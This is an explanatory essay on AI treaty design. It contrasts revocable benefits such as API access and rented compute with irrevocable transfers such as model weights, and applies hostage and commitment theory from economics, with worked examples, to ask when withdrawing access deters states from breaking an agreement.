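# Revocable access and irrevocable transfers as benefits of an AI treaty

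## What could an AI agreement offer its members, and which of it can be taken back?

Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states would accept limits, for example on how they train or use the most capable AI models. In return, they could receive benefits such as computing power, use of advanced models, training for their researchers or a share of the profits. These benefits give states a reason to join. They can also give members a reason to comply, because the provider of a benefit can threaten to withdraw it from a state that breaks the rules. The provider may be a state, a company or an international body, and the recipient is the member state that receives the benefit.

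Suppose a provider shares the same AI model with two states. It gives one a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which that state stores on its own computers. It gives the other access through an application programming interface (API), so that state's ministries and companies send requests over a network to the provider's computers, which run the model and return the answers. If both states break the agreement, the provider can cut off API access overnight, while the state with the weights can keep running its copy. The provider can refuse to send that state the next version of the model, but it has no ordinary way to delete a file on someone else's computer.

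API access is a revocable benefit because it lasts only as long as the provider keeps supplying it. A copy of the model's weights is an irrevocable transfer because the recipient can go on using it whatever the provider later does. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for safety engineers in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. A developer can easily update or shut down every instance of a model that it hosts behind an API, but it cannot decommission a model once the weights have been released or leaked in a security breach.

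No treaty in force offers benefits of this kind in exchange for limits on AI. The nearest thing is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, China had become the first of them to approve the agreement, and the organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states. Neither the ministry nor RCC mentions any limit on AI development that a member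 must observe to receive that access. The United States and China also have no binding AI agreement with each other. Their summit of 25 September 2026 produced only a promise to continue an "AI dialogue" and to discuss a way of giving notice of incidents, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

### What members could receive

States could share three kinds of benefits, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and partner institutions. These are the resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and the financial proceeds.

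Computing power, or compute, is among the most expensive resources in AI development. Developers train a model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and they need more compute whenever someone uses the finished model. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A provider can supply compute as hardware, which the recipient installs in its own data centre. It can also supply metered compute, which means renting out time on machines it controls and charging by the amount used. The GovAI researchers note that access to rented cloud machines can be "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn as needed". They list this as a convenience, since it lets a donor fit its support to different users and projects. Under a treaty, withdrawing metered compute could also serve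 as a penalty.

The other development resources are data and know-how. Some of the largest known training datasets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books. A dataset is a file, so a provider that has handed one over is in the same position as one that has handed over weights. Some know-how is written down as program code, model designs and procedures for refining a model after its first round of training. The rest is what researchers and engineers know from experience, which a provider can share through teaching or joint projects.

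A recipient can get access to a finished AI system through an application such as a chatbot, through an API on which its own programmers build services, or by receiving the model's weights. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that a program adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit the training data. Running the model means calculating with these numbers, so anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, copy it and retrain it for other purposes. When the deployer keeps the weights private, it fully controls the points of access, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, and can add safeguards such as content filters.

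Financial proceeds could reach recipients as cash, as a share of company profits, or as payments from an international fund. Recipients may prefer money to goods of equal cost because they can spend it on anything, including things unrelated to AI.

The GovAI groups follow the stages of production, so each contains some benefits that a provider can withdraw and some that it cannot. Development resources include both rented compute and training methods, and forms of access include both API access and weights. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) groups benefits by purpose instead: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. This grouping also mixes revocable and irrevocable benefits, since a technology transfer could mean an API account or a file. Anyone who wants to withdraw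 benefits as a penalty has to sort them again by what happens on withdrawal. The benefits below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to withdraw.

| Benefit | What stops at once | What the recipient still has | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | All use of the model | Saved outputs, software built around the model, staff experience | Software: until staff connect it to another model. Outputs and experience: while they stay relevant |
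| Metered compute | Running and future jobs; access to anything stored only on the provider's machines | Downloaded results, including any models trained there | As long as those models and results are useful |
| A place in joint research | Meetings, shared facilities, unpublished results | Past results, contacts, knowledge gained on the project | Some years, less if the project moves quickly |
| Money | Future payments | Money already received and whatever it bought | Until spent; purchases may last longer |
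| Trained researchers | Courses, placements, grants | The skills of people already trained | A working life, if they stay in the country and in practice |
| Owned chips | New deliveries, repairs, software updates | The chips and everything they can run | Several years, until they fail or newer chips make them uneconomic |
| Training methods | Further disclosures and advice | The methods already disclosed | Permanently, though the field may move on |
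| Weights | New versions and technical help | A working copy, with any changes the recipient makes | The file: indefinitely. Its lead over other models: perhaps months |

### Residual value

Revocability is a matter of degree, which is why every row of the table has an entry in both middle columns. API access leaves a recipient with more than it had before, even after the provider ends it, and a transfer of weights usually comes with later versions that the provider can withhold. The useful measure is residual value, which is what a recipient still has from a benefit after the provider withdraws it.

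Let V be what a benefit is worth to the recipient over the rest of the agreement if the supply continues, and R what the recipient keeps if it stops. A recipient that is cut off loses V − R. In an invented example, a state has API access worth $10 million a month and the agreement has 24 months to run, so V is $240 million. If the provider ends access today, the state keeps software and saved outputs worth $20 million. It loses $220 million, and R is about 8 per cent of V. Another state holds the weights of the same model, and running its own copy is worth the same $240 million. The provider has also promised it new versions worth $60 million, so V is $300 million. If cut off, this state loses only the new versions, and R is 80 per cent of V. Either state would lose less if it could get a substitute from another supplier.

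Residual value can also be negative. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider might go back on its commitments, and that a sudden withdrawal could leave recipients more vulnerable than they were before the arrangement. For example, a tax office that had replaced its old software with a service built on a foreign model would have neither after a cut-off. The recipient then loses more than the benefit was worth, which makes the penalty for breaking the agreement heavier. But it also lets the provider threaten to cut off a dependent state that refuses to adopt a policy unrelated to the agreement.

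How much a recipient keeps depends partly on who controls the machines running the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an option between API access and a full transfer of weights. The provider sends the model to a licensed organisation inside a member state, and that organisation offers API access to users. Someone would have to monitor the organisation to make sure that it does not copy the model, pass it on or retrain it to give it dangerous capabilities. Users would notice little difference from an ordinary API. After a breach, however, the host government could order the organisation to keep the service running even if the provider wanted to end it, unless a technical lock on the weights or chips prevented this.

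The benefits also depend on one another. Dennis and colleagues observe that training data and algorithms are of limited use to a country without the compute and skilled people to train models with them. Model weights are similarly of limited use without chips to run them. A provider that hands over the weights of a large model but rents out the compute can still stop most use of the model, if the recipient cannot find compute elsewhere. Adding up the lasting value of each benefit separately would therefore overstate what such a recipient keeps.

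Some residual value disappears without any action by the provider. Trained researchers emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only one-fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India were still there in 2022. Model weights lose their lead as free alternatives catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, says the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. If the gap stays that small, then within about a year a copy of today's best closed model will offer a state little that other states can't download for free.

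A transferred copy of a model's weights may remain dangerous to the other members of an agreement even after it has lost most of its commercial value. A model that can help someone develop a biological weapon can still do so after a better model appears.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity held at a given moment, such as ten thousand chips in a recipient's data centre. A flow is a quantity that arrives over a period, such as a promised ten thousand more chips each year. Withdrawing a benefit stops the flow but leaves the stock where it is, unless there is some technical or legal means of reaching into the recipient's territory.

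The drafters of an agreement can make many benefits either revocable or irrevocable. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. As long as the fund keeps the shares, it can stop paying dividends to a member that breaks the agreement. If it had given that member shares instead, the member would keep both the shares and their dividends. Similarly, a provider of training can pay for a university department once, or it can fund a new intake of students every year and stop after a breach.

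The residual value of a revocable benefit tends to grow while the agreement runs, because each course produces graduates and each year of joint research produces results. With metered compute, this value can increase all at once. A recipient may rent enough compute to train its own model and then download the weights, which are irrevocable because the recipient keeps them even if its account is closed. The compute used to train GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million.

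A provider can influence how fast this happens by choosing which kind of service to sell. Dennis and colleagues distinguish infrastructure services, which give users direct virtual access to the hardware and suit teams designing their own AI systems, from platform services, which come with ready-made tools and suit teams building applications. An application that relies on the platform's tools will probably fail when the account closes, but a model trained on rented hardware keeps working if the recipient has downloaded it. The GovAI researchers also suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' workloads to verify that nobody uses shared compute to train high-risk models. With the same check, a provider could detect a large training run before the recipient finishes it and downloads the weights.

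## What makes a hostage or a deposit secure a promise?

States that sign an AI agreement cannot count on a court to enforce it. An international tribunal can hear a dispute only if both sides accept its authority, and *Efficient Breach of International Agreements* (Morrison, 1994) points out that court-enforced damages hardly exist between states. A state that wants others to believe its promise therefore has to make sure it would be worse off if it broke it. One old way is to give a hostage, which is something of value that a party loses if it breaks its promise. The hostage may be a person, but economists also use the word for a house, a business or a reputation. A deposit is a hostage made up of money or assets, which the party hands over in advance and loses if it breaks its promise.

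Losing AI access for breaking an agreement is much like forfeiting a hostage or a deposit, so theories of hostages help explain when the threat of that loss will deter a state from a breach.

### Why anyone would give a hostage

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

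The seller can undermine the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The bet therefore works only if the third party is hard to reach, or has a reputation for never renegotiating that is worth more to it than the bribe. An international body that held deposits for a treaty would need the same sort of reputation.

A party can also bind itself in order to make a promise. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. The prisoner can confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has done no such thing, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then hurt the prisoner if he talks, and so has a reason to let him go. Schelling used the same example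 again in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

The same logic applies in ordinary business. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a company. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. Similarly, a state with nothing to lose by breaking an AI agreement may find no provider willing to make one with it.

### What the holder can do with the hostage

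In *Contract Law and the State of Nature*, Kronman (1985) studied promises that no third party enforces, where neither side is strong enough to make the other perform. Morrison, who applied Kronman's scheme to treaties, explains that Kronman distinguished hostages from collateral by their value to the holder. Collateral is an asset that the holder can seize and use, while a hostage in this narrower sense is an asset that the holder can destroy but that may be worthless to them.

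A threat to seize collateral is easier to believe, because the holder gains by carrying it out. But for the same reason, the holder may be tempted to seize it even when nobody has broken the agreement. In Kronman's example, one person promises another a calf, to be delivered once it is born, and hands over a golden goblet as security. If the goblet is worth as much to its holder as the calf, the holder loses nothing if the calf is never delivered. He may also decide to keep the goblet instead of accepting the calf.

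Governments use collateral too. Morrison gives the example of the United States freezing Iranian assets after Iran took American captives in 1979. The United States could have taken the assets for its own use, but it returned them after Iran released the captives.

Whoever holds money as collateral is particularly tempted to keep it, as Friedman shows in *The Hostage Problem* with a sale of rice. A buyer orders a hundred bushels for delivery in a month, and the seller asks for a deposit in case the buyer backs out. But the seller then has a reason to back out himself, since he could keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays a deposit instead, the buyer has the same temptation. Friedman's solution is for the buyer to leave his eldest son with the seller until he pays for the rice. The buyer badly wants his son back, and the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

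The economist Oliver Williamson brought the idea of hostages into the study of modern trade. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished commitments that support an exchange from threats made against a rival, and argued that economists had neglected the commitments. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, describes a king who has two daughters, one beautiful and one ugly, and loves them equally. Williamson advises him to offer the ugly one as a hostage, because losing her would hurt him just as much and her captor would have less reason to keep her.

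This advice applies when the hostage serves only to show that the king is likely to keep his promise. When the holder could lose something from a breach, Williamson wants the hostage to be worth as much to the holder as to the giver, so that the holder can use it to cover the loss. In his model, a supplier must buy special equipment to fill an order, and the buyer may cancel after the supplier has paid for it.

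In an invented example of the model, the product may turn out to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The equipment costs $15 and has no other use, and making the product costs another $20.

| If the buyer cancels | Price at which the supplier breaks even | Buyer cancels if the product is worth less than | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer loses nothing | $50 | $50 | $12.50 |
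| The buyer loses $15 and the supplier gets nothing | $40 | $25 | $13.13 |
| The buyer loses $15 and the supplier gets it | $35 | $20 | $17.00 |

A hostage helps the buyer a little even if it is useless to the supplier, because it makes cancellation rarer and so lowers the price. It helps much more if the supplier can use it. The buyer then cancels only when the product is worth less than it costs to make, which is also the best result for the two together.

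Williamson does not recommend posting money in every case, because a supplier who can keep the hostage may provoke a breach. It might, for instance, follow the letter of the contract while withholding information that the buyer needs. The supplier may also overstate what it has spent on equipment. A hostage that the holder cannot use is safer for the giver because it removes the temptation to cheat, but it also leaves the holder uncompensated if the giver breaches.

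### Raub's Hostage Game

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), the sociologist Werner Raub uses a simple model to show how large a hostage has to be. The model begins with a Trust Game between a trustor and a trustee. The trustor moves first and either withholds trust, which ends the game, or places it. If the trustor places trust, the trustee then honours or abuses it.

In an AI agreement, the provider could be the trustor and the recipient the trustee. The provider decides whether to sign and limit its own AI development. If it does, the recipient decides whether to keep its promise to do the same. The payoffs below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The notation is Raub's, where 1 marks the trustor and 2 the trustee.

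| Outcome | Provider | Recipient without a hostage | Recipient with a hostage worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | P1 = 0 | P2 = 0 | 0 |
| Recipient keeps the agreement | R1 = 20 | R2 = 20 | 20 |
| Recipient breaks the agreement | S1 = −10 | T2 = 30 | 30 − 12 = 18 |

Without a hostage, the recipient, who moves last, gets 30 by breaking the agreement and 20 by keeping it, so it will break the agreement. The provider foresees this, expects to lose 10, and refuses to sign. Both end up with nothing, although each could have had 20.

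In the Hostage Game, the trustee decides whether to post a hostage, and the trustor sees that choice before deciding whether to place trust. The trustee loses the hostage only if it abuses that trust. Suppose the recipient, as trustee, posts a hostage that it values at 12. Breaking the agreement would leave it with 18, so it prefers to keep the agreement and get 20. The provider, as trustor, can work this out and signs. The recipient gets 20 if it posts the hostage and nothing if it doesn't, so it posts the hostage voluntarily.

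Raub writes K2 for the value of the hostage to the trustee. The trustee keeps its promise if

K2 > T2 − R2.

The hostage must be worth more to the promiser than the extra gain from breaking the promise. Here that gain is 10, so a hostage worth 12 is enough and one worth 8 is not. The condition does not depend on the provider's loss, so a hostage worth 12 would deter this recipient even if a breach cost the provider a billion dollars. However, a provider with that much to lose would want to be very sure of its estimates of the recipient's gain and the hostage's value to the recipient.

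In the Norse myth of the wolf Fenrir, which Friedman retells, the hostage was too small to secure the promise. The gods wanted to tie the wolf up and promised to free him if he could not break the fetter. As a guarantee, the god Tyr put his right hand in the wolf's mouth. The gods valued a bound wolf more than Tyr's hand, so they broke their promise and Tyr lost the hand.

In the simple game, a trustee would post a hostage of any size because it never expects to lose it. Raub finds this implausible, and his fuller model includes the chance that things go wrong without a breach. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one. If a recipient that complies still has a one in ten chance of losing its hostage, a breach raises the chance of losing it by only 90 percentage points. A hostage of 12 then adds 10.8 to the expected loss from a breach, which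 still exceeds the gain of 10. With a one in five chance of error, it adds only 9.6, so the recipient gains by breaking the agreement.

A bigger hostage would restore the deterrent but make joining less attractive. With the same one in five chance of error, a recipient that always complied would lose a fifth of the hostage's value on average. Because the agreement is worth 20 to the recipient, it would refuse to post a hostage worth more than 100. Less reliable inspections narrow the range of hostages that both deter a breach and leave the recipient willing to join.

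### Binding, compensating and signalling

According to *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (Raub, 2004), a hostage can secure trust in three ways. It can bind the promiser by giving it more to lose from a breach. It can compensate the other side for a breach. It can also signal something about the promiser that the other side cannot observe, such as whether the promiser has any opportunity to cheat.

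Raub's main example is an employer who pays to train a new employee and fears that the employee will leave. If the employee agrees to repay the training costs on leaving early, the agreement both binds him and compensates the employer. Buying a house near the office also binds him, because leaving would mean moving again, but it would not compensate the employer. The purchase may also signal that he plans to stay. An employee who expects a job offer from another city would weaken his bargaining position by buying the house, while one who expects no such offer has less to lose. Raub shows that a hostage can work as a signal only if the reliable type loses less by posting it than the unreliable type does.

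The threat to withdraw AI access can bind a recipient that values the access and has no equally good substitute. However, withdrawing access provides very little compensation for a breach. A provider that closes a state's API account saves the cost of running the model and frees some computing power for other customers. The other members of the agreement, who may have suffered more from the breach, receive nothing unless the agreement passes that computing power on to them. Raub notes that in laboratory games, hostages that compensate the trusting side have a strong effect on trust and cooperation. Members that would be badly hurt by a breach may therefore want a money deposit as well.

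Accepting access is also a poor signal that a state will keep its promise, since almost any state would accept cheap use of a good model, even if it meant to break the promise. A state that opened its data centres to inspectors to qualify for access would reveal more, because a cheater has more to lose from inspections than an honest member does. But the signal would then be the state's acceptance of inspections, with access as the reward.

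### When the loss of future access deters a breach

A recipient of API access stands to lose a stream of benefits year after year, rather than a hostage handed over at the start. Under Morrison's general condition for agreements that rest on the loss of future benefits, a state complies if the benefits it expects when both sides comply, minus those it expects when neither does, exceed its gain from a violation.

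For a stream of access, let v be the value of the access to the recipient each year, and let u be its outside option, meaning the yearly value of the best substitute it could use after a cut-off. Each year without access then costs it v − u. The discount factor d shows how much a dollar next year is worth today. Let p be the probability that the provider detects the breach and ends access, and let G be the one-off gain from the breach. If the recipient breaks the agreement this year and the provider cuts it off from next year onwards, its loss in today's money is

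(v − u)(d + d² + d³ + …) = (v − u)d/(1 − d).

The recipient suffers this loss only with probability p, so the threat deters the breach if

p(v − u)d/(1 − d) > G.

Suppose access is worth $10 million a year to the recipient (v = 10), the best substitute is worth $4 million a year (u = 4), and a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today (d = 0.8). The provider has an even chance of detecting a breach (p = 0.5), and breaking the agreement would gain the recipient $10 million (G = 10). Losing access would cost the recipient $6 million a year. In today's money, that is $4.8 million for the first year, $3.84 million for the second, and so on, for a total of $24 million. Since the recipient has only an even chance of being cut off, its expected loss is $12 million. This is more than the $10 million gain, so the recipient keeps its promise. The threat of a cut-off deters it as well as a hostage worth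 $12 million would in Raub's game.

Small changes in these figures would remove the deterrent. If the substitute were worth 5 a year instead of 4, the expected loss would fall to 10 and the recipient would break even by breaching the agreement. If the substitute were still worth 4 but the chance of detection fell to 40 per cent, the expected loss would be 9.6 and the recipient would gain from a breach.

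The condition also implies that access cannot deter a breach if the state would gain too much from it. Suppose a forbidden model gave a state a military advantage worth $1 billion. With the same detection probability and discount factor, access would have to be worth over $500 million a year more than its substitute to deter the breach. A provider could offer that much to a large economy that used the provider's model everywhere, but hardly to a small state with a few thousand users.

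The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the agreement will end. A recipient that cares about the future as much as the present, but sees a 20 per cent chance each year that the agreement will collapse whatever it does, will count next year's access at 80 per cent of its value. Doubt that an agreement will last therefore weakens the penalties meant to sustain it.

### Why future access is not quite a hostage

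Some economists call future benefits a kind of hostage. Kronman instead classifies them as "hand-tying", where a party arranges its affairs so that it automatically loses something if it breaks a promise. The distinction matters because a recipient of AI access has never owned the access it could lose and has pledged nothing of its own.

Revoking access can impose only a limited penalty. A state that loses access falls back on the outside option it always had, so it loses at most the benefits it had yet to receive from the agreement. It ends up worse off than a non-member only if it has come to depend on the access, like a tax office that has replaced its old software. A state that loses a deposit, by contrast, is worse off than if it had never signed.

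Such dependence can turn a stream of benefits into a true hostage. Williamson reports that some franchise companies rent premises to their franchisees on short leases. If the company ends the franchise, the franchisee has to move out and loses what it spent fitting out the premises. Williamson adds that termination is a credible threat only if the franchisee bears such a loss. A government that spends heavily on building services around one provider's model puts its own money at risk in a similar way.

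The burden also falls on different parties. A promiser who gives a hostage and keeps his word gets the hostage back, so he may lose very little. A provider of AI access has to supply something valuable every year to have anything to withdraw, and if it hands over the weights instead, it has little left to withhold.

The most serious difference is that a deposit remains fully at risk until the last day of an agreement, while the value of future access shrinks as the end approaches. Suppose the agreement in the example above has a fixed end date. With nine years of supply left after the breach, the recipient's expected loss is 10.4, so it still has reason to comply. With eight years left, the expected loss is slightly under 10, and breaking the agreement becomes worthwhile.

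The economist Lester Telser, whose theory Williamson discusses, found that agreements which rest only on the threat of termination unravel if both sides know the final date. In the last year the recipient has no future access to lose, so it will break its promise. The provider foresees this and has no reason to supply access that year. The recipient then has nothing to lose in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Williamson's hostages can support an exchange with a known end, but an AI agreement that relies on access alone would have to be open-ended, or at least likely enough to be renewed.

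### Would the provider carry out the penalty?

All these conditions assume that a recipient caught breaking the agreement will lose the hostage or the access. But after a breach, the provider may do better by forgiving the recipient than by punishing it, and a recipient that foresees this will not be deterred. Raub's simple game avoids the problem by assuming that the trustee loses the hostage automatically, so nobody has to decide to take it.

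Friedman gives an example from the twelfth-century English civil war. John Marshal, who held a castle that King Stephen was attacking, asked for a three-day truce and promised to surrender if no help arrived. He gave his son William as a hostage. John used the truce to bring in supplies and troops, and when Stephen threatened to kill the boy, he replied that he could make more sons. Stephen let William live because he had come to like him and had nothing to gain by killing him.

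Withdrawing access can be easier to justify than destroying a hostage. Morrison argues that a state normally makes a concession in a treaty because it gets another in return, so once the other side stops delivering, returning to its earlier policy is in its own interest. This applies to a provider that supplies computing power at its own expense, purely in return for compliance, because it saves money by stopping. The argument is much weaker if the provider earns fees from the recipient or values the political influence that comes with the supply. It would lose those benefits by stopping, so it needs a further reason to do so.

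Repeated dealings can provide that reason. Schelling points out that carrying out one threat makes later threats more believable. Suppose cutting off a recipient that broke the rules costs a provider 5 in lost fees. If the provider does nothing, other members conclude that they can break the rules too, and their breaches cost it 2 a year from next year on. With a discount factor of 0.8, those breaches cost 8 in today's money, so the provider does better to cut the recipient off. If the agreement had only two years left to run, they would cost less than 3, and the provider would not cut the recipient off. The other members must also see both the breach and the response.

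A provider can make the penalty easier to carry out by dividing it into steps. Schelling observed that ending all aid to a country may hurt both sides so much that the recipient doesn't believe the threat. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is more believable, and the first few cuts show that more will follow. Metered compute and API access suit this approach because a provider can reduce a monthly allowance by a tenth as easily as it can close the account.

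Both sides also need to know what counts as a cut. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country's aid had been cut, and Schelling says this made the scheme implausible. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by publishing each member's normal allowance and the reduction for each kind of breach. A published schedule would also make it harder for the provider to excuse a breach when punishing it became inconvenient.

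Even so, repeated dealings make it possible for a rational provider to punish a breach but do not guarantee that it will. After a breach, provider and recipient may both prefer to resume the supply on new terms, and a provider with only one important customer has few others to deter by punishing. If the recipient doubts that the provider will punish a breach, p falls. Suppose the recipient in the earlier example expects the provider to act on only three out of four breaches that it detects. Then p falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the recipient's expected loss falls from 12 to 9, which is less than the 10 it would gain by breaking the agreement.

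## Why does a benefit lose its force as a penalty once it is handed over?

Once a recipient has the chips or the model weights, the provider can refuse to deliver more but can take back little, even if it is willing to punish every breach. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies how far two parties can cooperate when neither can take back what it has already given.

### Cooperation that can only rise

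In Lockwood and Thomas's game, two players each choose a level of cooperation every year. A player can raise or maintain its level but never lower it. Each player's payoff falls with its own cooperation and rises with the other's. One of their examples is disarmament, because a country may find it difficult to rebuild complex weapons it has destroyed.

Irreversibility helps cooperation because neither player can undo what it has already done, but it also removes the usual punishment. If one player stops cooperating, the other can't respond by returning to its old level of cooperation. It can only cancel the increases it had promised for later years.

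In one version of the game, a player's payoff each year is

partner's level − (own level)²/2.

If both choose level c, each gets c − c²/2. This is highest at c = 1, where each gets 0.5 a year. The discount factor is again 0.8.

If the players could lower their levels again, they could both start at 1. A player who stayed at 0 while its partner went to 1 would get 1 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the partner would drop back to 0. Cooperating would bring 0.5 every year, which is worth 2.5 in today's terms, so both players would cooperate fully from the start.

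If the players can't lower their levels, one who stays at 0 while the other goes to 1 gets 1 every year. It has no reason to cooperate, and a partner who foresees this will not go to 1. A smaller jump fails for the same reason. If both planned to go to 0.5 and stay there, a player who stayed at 0 instead would get 0.5 a year, while cooperating would bring only 0.375. Whatever final level the players agree on, each could skip the last step without losing anything. Cooperation therefore has to keep rising forever, in smaller and smaller steps.

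Lockwood and Thomas show that on the best possible path, each player is always just willing to take the next step. In this example, that gives the rule

next year's level = 0.4 + (this year's level)²/1.6,

starting from 0.4 in the first year.

| Year | Level of both players | Payoff that year if both take the step | Yearly payoff from then on to a player who stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.400 |
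| 2 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.402 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.417 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0.689 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| In the limit | 0.800 | 0.480 | 0.480 |

A player who refuses the first step gets 0.4 a year for ever, which is worth 2.0 today. A player who cooperates gets only 0.32 in the first year, but its payoff then rises towards 0.48, and the whole stream is also worth 2.0. The prospect of later increases is just enough to make up for what the player loses at first.

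The level never passes 0.8 because of the delay between a player's own step and its partner's next one. At level c, a small step lowers the player's payoff by about c per unit in every year from now on. The partner's next step raises it by 1 per unit, but only from next year, so that counts for 0.8. The partner's next step must be about c/0.8 times as large to make the player's step worthwhile. Below 0.8 this ratio is less than 1, so the steps can shrink and the level can settle. Above 0.8, each step would have to be larger than the one before, and the players would soon pass the level that is best for them.

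More patient players reach a higher level of cooperation. In this example, the limit is 0.95 with a discount factor of 0.95, and 0.99 with a discount factor of 0.99. But as long as payoffs are smooth, with no kinks or jumps, cooperation stays below the best level however patient the players are. The slow start may matter more than the final shortfall. At a discount factor of 0.8, the players end up with 96 per cent of the best yearly payoff, but the whole path is worth only 80 per cent as much as full cooperation from the first year.

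The result depends on the shape of the payoffs. Suppose each unit of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1, up to a fixed target. With a discount factor of 0.8, the players reach 37.5 per cent of the target in the first year, 61 per cent in the second and 76 per cent in the third, and eventually converge on it. If the discount factor is 0.5 or less, they never start cooperating.

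Lockwood and Thomas also consider a case where a large part of the benefit arrives only when the partner completes its contribution. The players then never finish contributing, and even very patient ones get about 0.5 a year, although finishing would give them 1.5. This is a problem for transfers of model weights, which are harder to divide than money or chips because nine-tenths of the file is of little use without the rest. A provider could still move in steps by handing over smaller or older models first.

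### From two equal players to a provider and a recipient

The two players in this game have the same payoffs and make the same kind of contribution, but a provider and a recipient differ in both. The provider might hand over chips or weights, while the recipient refrains from training certain models. The game is therefore an analogy for an AI agreement, and figures such as 0.4 and 0.8 can't be used to estimate the size of a first delivery.

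A provider of irrevocable transfers can still punish violations by withholding benefits, but only those it has not yet delivered. If it delivers everything at once, it has nothing left to withhold. If it delivers in stages, each stage gives the recipient a reason to comply until it arrives, but once the last stage arrives, the transfers give no further reason to comply.

The provider is in a weaker position than either player in the game. Lockwood and Thomas also considered a version in which each player can lower its level slightly. A cheat then gains more, because it can lower its level rather than just stop raising it, but its partner can also punish it more by cutting back in return. When the possible cut is small, the added punishment outweighs the added gain, so a little reversibility lets the players cooperate more. Under an agreement that rewards restraint with irrevocable transfers,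 only the recipient can cut back, because it can resume the forbidden training at any time but the provider cannot retrieve the chips.

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, analysed a similarly unequal relationship. A principal has to honour the current agreement but can refuse to make another, while an agent can take what the current agreement gives it and then break its side. Ray found that every efficient sequence of agreements that the agent never has reason to break eventually reaches the terms that are best for the agent. In his example of a lender and a borrower, the loans grow over time. Unless the borrower has the best terms from the start, it hands over everything it earns in the early years and keeps a profit only later.

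Late rewards work better because they deter a breach in every year before they arrive. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, a review of research on government borrowing, explain this by considering a country that decides each year whether to honour its debts. The country takes into account any benefits it expects in the future, so a benefit due in year five gives it a reason to comply in years one to four. With a discount factor of 0.8, a $20 million transfer due in year five is worth $8.2 million to the country in year one and $16 million in year four. The same transfer made on the day of signing gives it no reason to comply in later years.

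The drawback is that the recipient must trust the provider to deliver the benefit at the end. Ray notes this problem in an example where an employer's yearly profit rises at first, then falls to zero once the worker's best terms begin. The employer may then be tempted to abandon the arrangement.

### Countries that borrow and countries that save

Lenders to foreign governments face much the same problem as a provider of irrevocable transfers. Once a government has the money, the lender has few ways to get it back. Courts in the borrower's country may refuse to hear the case, and courts in the lender's country often refuse too. In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) argued that governments repay anyway because they fear losing access to future loans.

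In the simplest case, a country's income alternates between good and bad years. It borrows after a crop failure and repays after a good harvest, because it knows another failure will come. Lenders can work out the most they can safely lend, which is the amount at which the country's gain from not repaying equals the value of future borrowing. If the ups and downs are predictable, a country with a more variable income can borrow more, since it would suffer more without credit.

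The threat of cutting off loans does not deter a country from defaulting once it has no further use for them. *The Pure Theory of Country Risk* (Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz, 1986) applies this to a country that borrows to build factories and other capital. Eventually the country has enough capital that another borrowed dollar would earn no more than the interest on it. From then on the country would only be making payments to its lenders, so it stops paying. Lenders who foresee this never lend unless they have some other penalty.

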